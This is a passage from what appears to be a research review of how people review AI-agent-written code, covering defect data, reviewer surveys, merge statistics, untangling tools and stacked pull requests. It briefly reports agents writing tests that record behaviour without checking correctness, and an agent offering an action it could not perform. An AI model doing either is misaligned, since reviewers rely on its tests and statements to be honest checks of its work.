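The older studies mostly concern code that people wrote and could explain. An agent can run tests and repair mistakes before anyone sees the code. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined session transcripts for a codebase written entirely by AI. Claude wrote code on 105 occasions, and on 15 of them it made a mistake that it corrected before committing the code. Eight of the mistakes were in tests, four were in the program's own code, and three were failures to update tests after a correct change. These are small numbers from one project, but they suggest that a reviewer sees only the mistakes that earlier checks missed.

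Those mistakes may be harder to find, which would make k lower. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who use language models. In that survey, syntax errors were the easiest to fix, while misunderstandings of the request, unconfirmed assumptions and omitted edge cases were hard to diagnose. To catch a misunderstanding, a reviewer has to know what the code was supposed to do, since the code itself may look sensible.

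Passing tests are also less reassuring when the agent wrote them. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which many agent-written tests reported what a program did without firmly checking that its behavior was correct. Agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved.

Repetitive code could raise k, as it seems to have done in the refactoring. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues that found more redundancy in agents' code than in people's. But repetitive code can still be hard to review, since a wrong value in one of ten similar blocks is easy to overlook. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) found that agents' bug fixes often contained both duplicated text strings and code with complicated logic.

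If the author can't explain a change, the reviewer has to work out its purpose alone. Gao and colleagues warn that developers may use generated code without fully understanding it, although they offer little evidence on how often this happens. Comments in the code might help. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) found that the median change by Copilot, Cursor or Claude Code included comments, while the median human change had none. But if the comments only describe what the code does, the reviewer still won't know whether anyone wanted the change.

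### How many defects agent-written code contains

The number of defects that reviewers miss depends on how many there are to begin with:

defects missed = lines × defects per line × (1 − share found).

*Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a laboratory finding by Wessling that 45% of AI-generated samples failed security tests. Without a figure for people given the same tasks, this finding doesn't show that AI writes worse code than they do.

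Comparisons in real projects are more favourable to AI-generated code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) used static analysis, which scans code for suspicious patterns without running it. AI-generated code triggered 10.04 alerts per thousand lines, 26% fewer than the 13.56 for human code. High-risk alerts were about equally common in both. An alert isn't necessarily a defect, and static analysis can't detect that an agent misunderstood its task.

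Kraishan followed merged pull requests for 90 days and looked for signs that someone had reverted (undone) them.

| Who wrote the pull request | Median lines changed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52 | 11.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 6.1% |
| Devin | 61 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 10.5% |

Only Codex and Devin had revert rates significantly different from people's. Claude Code's did not, although its pull requests were nearly ten times as long as the human ones and might be expected to let more defects through. But the comparison included only 267 of them, too few to rule out a moderately higher or lower rate. The measure is also crude because Kraishan searched for revert messages among later edits to each pull request's most-changed file, and some of those reverts may have undone other people's work.

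The size of Claude Code's changes affected the security results. Kraishan found at least one suspicious pattern, such as a password written into the code, in 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, compared with 4.6% of human ones and 2.9% of those from all five agents together. Per line, the difference between Claude Code and humans was negligible.

Two other studies looked at bugs that people fixed later. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues traced bug fixes back to the commits that had probably caused the bugs. Agents' merged pull requests contained such commits about as often as people's, or slightly less often. The difference was significant only in the last quarter of each project's period of agent use.

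*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) checked who had made the last commit to a file before a human fixed a bug in it. Claude Code had made that commit only a third as often as its share of all commits would suggest. This result probably makes the agents look better than they are, because it leaves out bugs that agents fixed themselves, and more than half of Claude Code's commit messages mentioned bug fixes.

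Most of this evidence concerns code that had already passed review. If agents' merged code has few bugs, the agents may have written few, or reviewers may have caught many. Maintainers also rejected a lot of the worse work. In Kraishan's data, maintainers merged 83% of Codex's pull requests but only 54% of Devin's.

Some of the field evidence is unfavourable. Bhati cites SWE-chat, a Stanford dataset of 6,000 coding sessions, in which agent-written code had more security vulnerabilities than human-written code. Bhati also cites a 2025 Google survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, which associated greater AI use with less stable software delivery but can't show that AI was the cause.

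On balance, agents' code in public projects seems to have about as many defects per line as people's code, or somewhat fewer. Much of the data comes from 2025, and newer agents may well do better, but they would have to do much better to make up for the extra code. In the example where the amount of code tripled and missed defects rose from 37 to 216, agents' code would need about 83% fewer defects per line to bring missed defects back to 37. If defects were 26% rarer, as the static-analysis alerts were, reviewers would still miss about 160.

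## How people review agent-written changes in practice

Reviewers report that oversized changes have become more common and that they often review less thoroughly than they would like. This fits the decline that the older findings predict but doesn't confirm it. Field studies of agent-written changes have mostly recorded opinions, comments, waiting times and merges. None counts the defects that human reviewers find and miss in changes of different sizes.

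### What reviewers at one company report

Newman and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company, then surveyed 2,590 others there in July and August 2026. The researchers asked different people different questions, so 638 to 905 people rated how often each problem occurred, and 242 to 317 said how it had changed since colleagues began writing code with AI.

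| Problem | Met it at least half the time | Now more common | Now less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 40% | 34% | 34% |
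| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |

These are percentages of respondents, so the first row doesn't mean that 47% of changes were too large. Respondents decided for themselves what "too large" meant, and they answered about all the changes they review, including those written by hand.

More respondents thought descriptions had improved than thought they had worsened, and opinions on testing were evenly split. If respondents were simply fed up with AI, they would probably have complained about these too, so their complaints about size are more credible. But only about 9% of the people invited took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

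One interviewee described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but introduced a fault in how people view their mail almost all the time. The team noticed only after adding the code to the product. Interviewees said that subtly incorrect changes like this often pass their tests and look right to anyone who doesn't know that part of the program well.

Changes are harder to review when their authors don't understand them. One interviewee said that when asked why they had done something, authors replied that the AI had done it and they had left it that way. Another used to review code from colleagues with good records less rigorously, but now checks every change as closely as an intern's. That takes more time per change, and the number of changes is rising. Among survey respondents, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder, and 22% said it had become easier.

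The answers about thoroughness come closest to evidence that reviewers miss more, but people are poor judges of what they miss. For example, most of Fregnan and colleagues' participants didn't notice any effect of file position. How rushed or thorough a reviewer feels may not show whether they caught the serious bugs.

Of all respondents, 82% had used AI to help with reviewing, mostly to understand changes, and large majorities of those asked thought it had made their reviews better and faster. Yet people who used it found it slightly harder to keep up than people who didn't. This is most likely because overloaded reviewers look for help, but the result gives no sign that AI has solved the problem of volume.

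### Which remedies reviewers consider helpful

Newman and colleagues also asked which remedies people had used or seen others use, and which two had helped most. The table shows six of the fourteen remedies.

| Remedy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own change before submitting it, by hand or with AI | 41% | 27% |
| Tell reviewers more about the author's intent | 36% | 26% |
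| Document unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Require changes to be ready before review, for example with a passing build | 41% | 15% |
| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Block changes over a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |

Blocking large changes looks unpopular, but few people had experience of it. Assuming people named only remedies they had used or seen, about 61% of those familiar with size limits put them in their top two (11 ÷ 18). The equivalent figure for self-review is 66%. These shares are only a rough guide, because someone who knew just two remedies would almost certainly have named both.

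These findings are all about perceived helpfulness, which Newman and colleagues warn doesn't demonstrate effectiveness. A size limit could make reviewing more pleasant without helping reviewers find more defects. Self-review could reduce the number of defects that reach the reviewer, which would be useful even if the reviewer still caught the same share.

Reviewers elsewhere also want changes of limited scope. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*. Respondents didn't reject AI-written pull requests outright, but their willingness to review one depended on whether it had a bounded scope, a rationale that fitted the project, evidence beyond automated checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. These answers are also self-reports, and some concern hypothetical cases.

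### Most early agent pull requests had no recorded review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from the AIDev dataset, in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 20,621 (61.4%) had no recorded review. Only AI agents reviewed 7,625 (58.8%) of the remaining 12,975, only people reviewed 1,316 (10.1%), and both reviewed 4,034 (31.1%). The paper's text gives the last share as 40.34%, but the counts and the paper's table show that 31.1% is correct.

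People therefore left a visible review on only 15.9% of these pull requests. A comparison with human-written pull requests in the same projects suggests that this low rate does not reflect widespread neglect of agents' work.

| | Agent pull requests, all projects | Agent pull requests, shared projects | Human pull requests, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61.4% | 28.9% | 34.5% |
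| Review by AI agents only | 22.7% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Review involving a person | 15.9% | 30.1% | 30.8% |

In the shared projects, people took part in reviewing agents' and humans' pull requests about equally often. The high overall share of agent pull requests with no recorded review comes mostly from the other projects, where the share was about 74% (17,840 of 23,980). Those projects may have looser review habits in general, or most of them may be one person working with an agent.

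In the shared projects, 26% of human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Reviewers may have read the changes carefully before giving some of these instructions, so a smaller share of ordinary comments doesn't necessarily mean less scrutiny.

The 61% figure is also probably out of date. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed public projects over a longer period. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, the share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human pull requests. Developers seem to have started treating agent code more like other code.

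However, much of this review is not independent. Agarwal and colleagues found that only the developer who had invoked the agent examined the code in 40.1% of agent pull requests. The corresponding figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

### Why a missing comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code

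A maintainer can read a change carefully, find nothing wrong and merge it without writing anything. Duma and colleagues count such a pull request as unreviewed because they can't tell it apart from one that nobody opened. The developer who gave the agent its task may also have read the code before the pull request existed.

Some reviews now happen where these studies don't collect data. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) describes Delta, a tool from the software company Zed in which developers review and revise code inside their conversations with an agent. Zed has turned off pull requests for Delta's own code, to which 33 people had committed 570 changes by mid-September 2026. Even when a pull request follows such a conversation, it may contain no comments. Treude and Baltes point out that figures for unreviewed code could therefore rise even if people read every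 change.

The records of rejected pull requests are also incomplete. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) inspected 353 of them by hand for *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* and found no visible reason for 33.1% of the rejections. Presumably most of these had a reason that nobody wrote down. Of 364 merged agent pull requests, 79.1% showed neither a round of feedback and revision nor a correction by the reviewer. This was true of 165 out of 167 from OpenAI's Codex but only 11 out of 49 from Copilot. Differences in how careful reviewers were probably don't explain the whole gap. Codex users may do more of their checking before they open the pull request, or may give Codex easier tasks.

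A comment doesn't prove that somebody read the code. Duma and colleagues count brief remarks such as "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review.

### Faster merges, longer waits and more rounds

Agarwal and colleagues found that developers merge agent pull requests several times faster than human ones and discuss them less, even per changed line. A quick merge leaves little time for reading, as in the hasty reviews that McIntosh and colleagues describe, but the edits may be routine or the developer may have already checked the code.

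Reviewers' habits may change as they see more agent code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in 2025, and compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones.

| | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
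| Median wait from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The number of comments on specific lines also fell, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The median size of the pull requests stayed about the same, so smaller changes don't explain the trend. Approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

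Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers check less carefully after many uneventful reviews. They argue that people who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more often but keep inspecting as closely. Measuring inspection by comments weakens this argument. If the agents' code got better, reviewers would find fewer problems, so they would comment less and approve more even if they read just as carefully. The researchers had no measure of code quality and acknowledge that the agents may have improved.

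Yu and colleagues' study also seems to conflict with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that human review of agents' work became more common. However, Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, around when that increase begins. The two studies also measure different things. More pull requests can get a human review while each review becomes more superficial.

The longer wait is no evidence of slower reading, because it includes time in the queue.

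When a human reviewer starts a discussion, it tends to last slightly longer for agent-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations attached to particular blocks of code in 300 projects. Conversations that a person started averaged 1.76 comments for human-written code and 11.8% more for agent-written code, or about one extra comment in every five conversations. Agent-written code could still get less discussion overall, because the data exclude pull requests that nobody commented on.

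More rounds of review don't always mean more scrutiny. In one example, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its change into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, then said it couldn't create pull requests. The conversation ran to 16 turns and ended with the reviewer complaining that the agent had offered something it couldn't do.

Discussion also seems to be a worse sign for agents' pull requests than for humans'. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that each additional reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of merging for human pull requests and 2.8% lower odds for agents'. Over ten comments, that compounds to about 31% higher odds for humans' pull requests and 25% lower for agents'. Comments on agents' code may more often mean that it needs a lot of correction.

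*When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that larger agent-written pull requests were less likely to be merged, even after accounting for which agent wrote them and how much reviewers engaged. Reviewers may have found more defects in these changes, or may have been unwilling to read them. Merge rates can't distinguish between these explanations, and they don't measure the defects left in the large changes that maintainers accepted.

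### Reading code that carries an AI label

Eye tracking avoids some of the problems with comments by recording what people look at. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used it to test whether reviewers read code differently when they think an AI wrote it.

Thirty-two practitioners from 20 organisations each reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code before October 2021, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of CodeForgeAI, an invented tool. Each passage was labelled for some participants but not others, so differences between passages can't explain the results.

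The researchers measured how long people's eyes rested on each passage and how far they jumped between resting points. They treated short jumps as a sign of thorough reading and long jumps as a sign of skimming.

Participants spent longer on the labelled passages, especially the more complex ones. On six lines with nested conditions, they spent about 5 seconds more than the usual 15. On a 25-line passage they spent about 15 seconds more, an increase of 60%. The length of the jumps didn't change, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people took more time but were no more thorough.

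That conclusion depends on a narrow measure of thoroughness. Someone who reads a passage twice makes jumps of the same length as someone who reads it once, but may well understand it better. In Baum and colleagues' experiment, review time was the best predictor of how many defects people found, so the extra seconds could be useful.

It's also unclear whether distrust of AI caused the extra time. The label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and the researchers highlighted the labelled passage. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review, and some looked back and forth between it and the code to check that they matched. A highlighted human-written specification might have had a similar effect.

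The researchers planted faults in all four files but did not score whether participants found them, and they told participants that their performance would not be assessed. The results suggest that reviewers don't automatically approve a short piece of code because an AI wrote it. They don't show how people review a 2,000-line change, or how they review at the end of a day spent checking agents' work.

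### Knowing the code outside the change

The size of the existing program may matter as well as the size of the change. Farrag counted how often review comments on agent pull requests name existing code elsewhere in the project. The odds of such a reference were 1.35 times as high for each tenfold increase in the number of the project's code files (confidence interval 1.15 to 1.59).

The effect is modest. If 5% of comments in a project with 300 code files referred to existing code elsewhere, the estimate implies about 6.6% in a project with 3,000. Most of the increase came between small and mid-sized projects, and the estimates for large projects were imprecise.

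Human pull requests showed a similar pattern, so there's little evidence that agents in particular make reviewers supply more of this knowledge. Comments also include only what reviewers knew and chose to mention. If a reviewer doesn't know that the project already has a suitable function, they can't point out that an agent has written a second one. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 27% of respondents said that at least half the time they encountered code that duplicated existing functionality.

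### No direct test of size with agent-written changes

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have varied the size of agent-written changes and counted the defects people found in them. Existing studies of human reviewers measure other things.

| Study | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Newman and colleagues; Rahman and colleagues | Reviewers' own reports |
| Duma and colleagues | Recorded reviews and comments |
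| Agarwal and colleagues | Recorded reviews, comments and merge times |
| Yu and colleagues | Approvals, comments and waiting times |
| Zhong and colleagues | Length of conversations and the edits that followed |
| Peralta and colleagues | Visible reasons for merging or rejecting |
| Khojah and colleagues | Reading time and eye movements |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Later bugs that they traced back to merged changes |

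Later bugs are the closest of these to an outcome that matters, but they also depend on how many defects the author introduced.

The closest study to the missing experiment used AI reviewers. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 review tasks from public projects, each based on a real change with a bug that people had later confirmed. The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, identified the bug among its five most serious findings in 71.9% of tasks. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before merging and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards.

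AI reviewers did worse on larger changes and on changes that mixed different kinds of edits, after controlling for other features of the change and the bug. They also had more trouble with bugs that required combining information from different places, as did the people in Baum and colleagues' experiment. But part of the size effect could come from the scoring, which limited reviewers to five findings and gave credit only for the known bug. A large change may contain several other real bugs, and a reviewer that reported five of those would get no credit.

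These results can't replace data on people, who tire and hurry in ways that software doesn't. We also can't assume that a person working with an AI reviewer does better on large changes. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which expert developers who received AI-generated reviews found more minor issues but did not find a greater number of serious ones or save time.

Treude and Baltes plan an experiment that will measure how many defects people find in agent-written changes, how many false alarms they raise and how long they take. Some participants will see only the code, while others will also see the prompt, a short rationale or the full record of the agent's session. The experiment will not vary the size of the change.

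## Ways to divide a large change

Suppose a developer adds gift cards to an online shop and submits 1,200 lines for review. About 500 lines rename a function from "getCost" to "getPrice" wherever it appears. Another 200 introduce an interface (a list of functions that every payment method has to provide) and adapt the existing card payments to it. The remaining 500 add gift cards as a new payment method, with tests.

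The developer could untangle the change by separating edits that serve different purposes. The rename would make sense even if the shop never sold a gift card, so it can be a separate change. The other 700 lines serve one purpose, so untangling can't divide them further.

To divide the change further, the developer has to split the feature itself. The 500 lines of gift-card code depend on the 200-line interface, so the developer submits the interface first and builds the gift-card code on top of it. These dependent changes form a stack.

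If an agent writes the code, the developer can also divide the work before any code exists, by asking for the rename, then the interface, then a way to look up a gift card's balance, then a way to spend it. Nobody then has to split up a 1,200-line change. But the developer has to choose the divisions in advance, and writing the gift-card code may reveal that the interface should have been different.

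Untangling is easier to automate than stacking because it separates largely unrelated parts of a change, while stacking splits code that belongs together. Researchers have tried several methods of automating untangling.

### Grouping edits by definitions and uses

Barnett, Bird and colleagues, in *Helping developers help themselves*, describe ClusterChanges, a Microsoft tool that groups the edits in a change. It mainly relies on the idea that code that defines something belongs with code that uses it. Freire (2016), in *Automatic Decomposition of Code Review Changesets in Open Source Software Projects*, rebuilt the tool for Java and sets out the method, which takes the changed files as input:

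1. Mark each unbroken run of added or modified lines, splitting any run that crosses from one function into another. Ignore deleted lines.
2. Link two runs if one defines something, such as a function or a variable, and the other uses it.
3. Link two runs if both use something that the changed files define but the change itself leaves alone.
4. Link two runs if they are in the same function.
5. Put all runs that are linked, directly or through other runs, into one group.

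Freire's example is a small program that stores people's names. A developer fixes two functions that used the first name instead of the last name, and also adds each person's age. The age edits are a new variable and two functions that use it, so step 2 links them. Both fixed functions use the existing last-name variable, so step 3 links those. Nothing connects the two sets, so the output is one group for the fix and another for the new feature.

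The method would do worse on the gift-card change. If the gift-card code calls "getPrice", step 2 links it to the renamed definition and so to the whole rename. The gift-card code also uses the new interface, so all 1,200 lines would end up in one group. One line that serves two purposes is enough to join unrelated edits, although Freire reports that Barnett and colleagues never found this in their tests.

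The errors they found were missed links between related edits. For example, when a developer renames similar local variables in many functions, the tool doesn't group those edits together. It also misses some links between functions that are connected only by indirect calls.

A blog summary of the Microsoft paper, also called *Helping Developers Help Themselves* (2015), gives results for 1,000 changes to Microsoft Office. Nearly 42% contained more than one group that extended beyond a single function. Missed links inflate this figure because they make one purpose look like several. Of 20 developers who saw how the tool had grouped their own changes, 16 said these larger groups were correct and complete, but on average about a third of the changed functions in a review were outside them. Freire found a similar pattern in 1,000 pull requests from ten popular open-source Java projects.

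### Recognising repeated edits

Tao and Kim (2015), in *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, used a method that catches some of the links ClusterChanges misses. Its input is every changed line, including deleted ones. It treats two lines as related if:

- both change only the formatting,
- one depends on the other, according to an analysis of how statements affect each other, or
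- both are the same kind of edit with nearly the same difference in text, or both belong to new functions with similar names.

As in ClusterChanges, lines that are linked directly or through other lines form a group. In one change to a mathematics library, a developer added ".clone()" to five lines so that other code would receive copies of some internal data. The last rule groups these lines even though none depends on another.

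Tao and Kim read 453 changes from four open-source projects and found that 78 (17%) addressed more than one issue. Three people agreed on how to divide each of the 78, and the method produced exactly the same division for 54 of them (69%). Requiring an exact match is strict, since there is often more than one sensible way to divide a change. However, the researchers ran the method only on changes they already knew addressed more than one issue. A tool in everyday use would also process the other 83%, and the test didn't measure how often it would divide those unnecessarily.

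Some of the method's errors came from small differences in text. It separated two edits that each removed an unnecessary type conversion, because one removed "(long)" and the other "(int)". It also made some groups too large, for example by grouping routine removals of the word "this" with more important edits.

Tao and Kim's method for dividing changes isolated a real bug in the build tool Ant. A developer had renamed a function's input, but the next line still used the old name, so the input had no effect. The tests didn't catch the mistake, and the developer fixed it in a later change. The method put these few lines in their own group, where a reviewer might have noticed the mistake more easily. Tao and Kim found this case after the fact, so it shows only that untangling could help.

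### Asking language models what belongs together

Edits can serve one purpose without any visible link in the code. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (Hou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test that creates a search index, queries it and deletes it. A developer changed the index's name in all three places. The three edits don't depend on each other or look alike, but a person can see that they belong together.

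ColaUntangle divides a change using three language-model agents. The first receives the edits and a map of the explicit dependencies between them, including dependencies that pass through unchanged code. The second receives the edits and the code immediately connected to them, and looks for implicit links such as a shared purpose or similar wording. Each proposes a grouping and explains it. The third agent combines the proposals, and the first two then accept the result or object to it, for up to three rounds. The output assigns every changed statement to a group, with an explanation.

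Hou and colleagues tested it on 1,612 tangled changes in C# and about 14,000 in Java. They measured accuracy as the share of changed statements that each method put in the right group.

| Method | C# | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues' rules | 7% | 17% |
| Best earlier method (a neural network) | 50% | 38% |
| One language model with a simple prompt | 60% | 59% |
| ColaUntangle | 72% | 69% |

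The paper reports that ColaUntangle improves accuracy by 44% for C# and 82% for Java, relative to the best earlier method. In percentage points, these gains are 22 and 31. A single language model with a simple prompt achieved 10 of the 22 points for C# and 21 of the 31 for Java, and ColaUntangle's extra steps added the rest.

The 7% score for Barnett and colleagues' rules looks hard to reconcile with the approval of 16 out of 20 developers. Part of the reason may be that the developers judged only the larger groups, while the score also counts every edit that the rules left on its own.

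At 72% accuracy, the tool would still put roughly 340 lines of the gift-card change in the wrong group. Accuracy tended to be lower in projects with larger changes, where people would need the tool most. The main tests used DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, so current models may do considerably better.

Better models won't remove all the errors, however, because some of the "correct" answers are doubtful. The researchers created the tangled changes by combining real changes that supposedly had one purpose each. They then examined 50 of ColaUntangle's errors: it had divided the code too finely in 34 and too coarsely in 16. In 17 of the 34, ColaUntangle had split an original change that actually mixed several activities. Most of the coarse errors involved two separate changes that made nearly identical edits.

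People also disagree about what counts as one purpose. In one case, ColaUntangle put a bug fix in one group and its tests in another, exactly matching the original changes. A developer gave this result a low score because they saw fixing the bug and testing the fix as the same task.

None of the three methods compiles or tests each group, so a group may be easy to read but impossible to merge separately. Accurate grouping also does not guarantee better reviews. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) found that dividing a change did not affect the number of defects reviewers found.

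### How a stack works

The gift-card developer would put the rename at the bottom of the stack because the later code uses the new name. The interface goes next, and the gift cards go on top. A reviewer who opens the gift-card pull request sees only its 500 lines, without the 700 in the two pull requests below it. Three people can review the changes at the same time while the developer keeps building on top of them.

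Stacked pull requests merge from the bottom up. According to GitHub's *Stacked pull requests*, a pull request can merge only when it and everything below it have the required approvals and pass the required tests. The team can merge the whole stack at once, or merge only the rename and leave the other two open. If it merges only the rename, GitHub automatically rebases the other two, reapplying them to the new version of the code (GitHub, *Stacked pull requests are now in public preview*, 2026).

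A correction near the bottom of a stack causes more work. If a reviewer asks for a different interface, the gift-card code still builds on the old one and needs rebasing. InfoQ (2026) cites the developer Alan West, who points out that with Git, the version-control system that GitHub is built on, developers have to rebase each change in turn by hand. West considers three or four pull requests the practical limit for a stack, because the effort of tracking dependencies in a larger one outweighs the benefits for review.

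GitHub's tool can now rebase a whole stack with one command. But it can't check whether the gift-card code still makes sense with the new interface, so a reviewer who already approved that code may need to reread it.

GitHub's built-in support for stacked pull requests is new. GitHub had a waiting list for a private preview earlier in 2026 and opened a public preview on July 30. *Stacked pull requests generally available* (GitHub, 2026) announced the full release on October 6, for all plans on github.com. Coding agents can also create stacks. With the October release, a team can rebase an otherwise unchanged stack onto a newer version of the main branch without losing its approvals, even in projects that normally cancel approvals after new edits.

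According to the preview's documentation, all branches of a stack must be in the same repository. Outside contributors to open-source projects usually work in their own copies of the repository, so stacks would be of little use to a project like DataFusion, which receives many agent-written changes from strangers.

GitHub reports that projects using stacks merged 9% more code than their peers after the preview began. Teams that try a new feature early may have been more active anyway, and the figure doesn't measure how many defects their reviewers found.

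Other tools supported stacks long before GitHub did. *How Developers Use Relation Chains in Gerrit-Based Review Ecosystems* (Belhouchette, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026) lists Gerrit, Phabricator, Graphite and Meta's ghstack, and notes that Linux developers were sending series of dependent patches before these tools existed. The study covered 15 open-source projects that use Gerrit, where stacks are called relation chains. The prevalence of chains ranged from 5% to 49% across the projects.

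In one chain of five changes, developers of OpenStack's networking software split a clean-up of code-checker warnings by type of warning. All five merged. In another project, a reviewer had to tell an author that a change couldn't merge because the author had abandoned the one it depended on. Changes in chains also took a median of 2.6 times as long to merge as single changes of similar size.

### Pomona's small changes at Bloomberg

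*Pomona* (Williams, Evripiotis and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Bloomberg that looks for small improvements to existing code and submits each one separately. The agent keeps a list of tasks in a text file alongside the code. When the list runs low on suitable tasks, three sub-agents search for more. One looks for stricter automatic code checks that the team could turn on, another for outdated comments and unused code, and the third for missing tests, overlong functions and departures from the team's coding standards.

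Pomona ranks each task by how much it would help and how easy the result would be to review. A task counts as easy to review if it is fully automated, repetitive, or limited to one file or rule, or if it leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. Pomona takes the top task, makes the edits, runs the project's tests and opens a pull request, which a person must approve.

The instructions call for about 10 changed lines. If a task needs more, Pomona does part of it and adds the rest to the list as later tasks. For example, it can turn on a new check for one directory and add a separate task for each of the others. Each later task gets its own pull request, possibly weeks later, so the reviewer doesn't have to review the whole change at once.

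Pomona's first team received 39 pull requests in about three months, from mid-March to mid-June 2026.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Merged | 32 (82%) |
| Rejected | 7 |
| Median lines changed | 37 |
| Range of lines changed | 5 to 168 |
| Median files changed | 4 |
| Median time until merged or rejected | 2 hours 14 minutes |

Four of the seven rejected pull requests were duplicates, which Pomona produced when someone ran it again before the team had reviewed its earlier work. The team rejected two others for their formatting and one without explanation. Of the 32 pull requests the team merged, 28 needed no further edits.

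The agent often exceeded the 10-line target, especially on repetitive work, as the median of 37 lines shows. An instruction evidently limits an agent less than a rule enforced by software. The team has since raised the limit to 100 lines and added an automatic check that rejects anything larger. Nine of the 39 pull requests would have failed that check.

Only five of the merged pull requests moved leftover work into later tasks, so the trial provides little evidence of how well this works. The tasks were also easy, with 26 of the 39 fixing violations of a code checker's rules. Pomona has a category for valuable tasks that are hard to review, labelled "Worth doing, plan the split", but never reached it because there were always easier tasks. The trial therefore doesn't show that an agent can divide something like the gift-card feature into sensible steps. Williams and colleagues list dividing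 large tasks reliably as future research.

Small changes can also add up to a lot of reviewing. The team chose to start each run by hand and aimed for one pull request a day. In a separate survey of 12 Bloomberg engineers who didn't use Pomona, 10 liked the small changes, but some worried that Pomona would create more work for reviewers or make edits that weren't worth their time.

### What makes a piece reviewable

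A good piece has one purpose, so the reviewer knows what to check. The 500-line rename is long, but the reviewer only has to check that every edit is part of the same rename. Pomona's larger pull requests also typically applied one rule to a whole file or directory, and the team merged more than half of those over 100 lines within the same business day. A 100-line piece that changes both how the shop calculates tax and how it stores passwords would be harder to review.

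Each piece should also build and pass its tests without the pieces above it. If the team merges the interface and then drops the gift cards, the shop still has to work. GitHub helps enforce this by checking every pull request in a stack against the rules for the branch the stack will be merged into. But passing tests show little if the tests for a piece are in a later one, so tests should normally go with the code they check.

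The hardest requirement is to keep code together if a reviewer has to understand it together. Suppose the interface has a function called "charge" that expects an amount in cents, but the gift-card code passes it an amount in euros. A customer who spends 25 euros would lose only 25 cents from the card. The function handles cents correctly and the call looks sensible, so a reviewer has to compare them to find this delocalized defect. The stack puts them in separate changes, and if different people review those changes, neither may look at both.

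Barnett and colleagues' rules would not split the change here, because they link a new function to new code that calls it. A developer who builds a stack makes such splits deliberately. One precaution is to have the same person review both changes with the interface open beside the gift-card code.

The developer could also divide the feature so that the first piece contains the interface and the simplest gift-card payment, in which one card covers the whole price. Later pieces could add partial payments and refunds. The first piece might then have 350 lines instead of 200, but its reviewer would see both the function that takes cents and the code that passes it euros.

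## Whether dividing a change helps reviewers

Reviewers in the experiment by Baum and colleagues found a larger share of the defects in a small change than in two large ones. This result doesn't show that dividing a large change would help, because someone who reviews all the pieces still has as many lines to read. Di Biase and colleagues tested division directly by giving people the same edits as either one pull request or two. People with two pull requests raised fewer false alarms, but they didn't find more defects, show a better understanding of the edits or finish significantly sooner.

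### The same edits as one pull request or two

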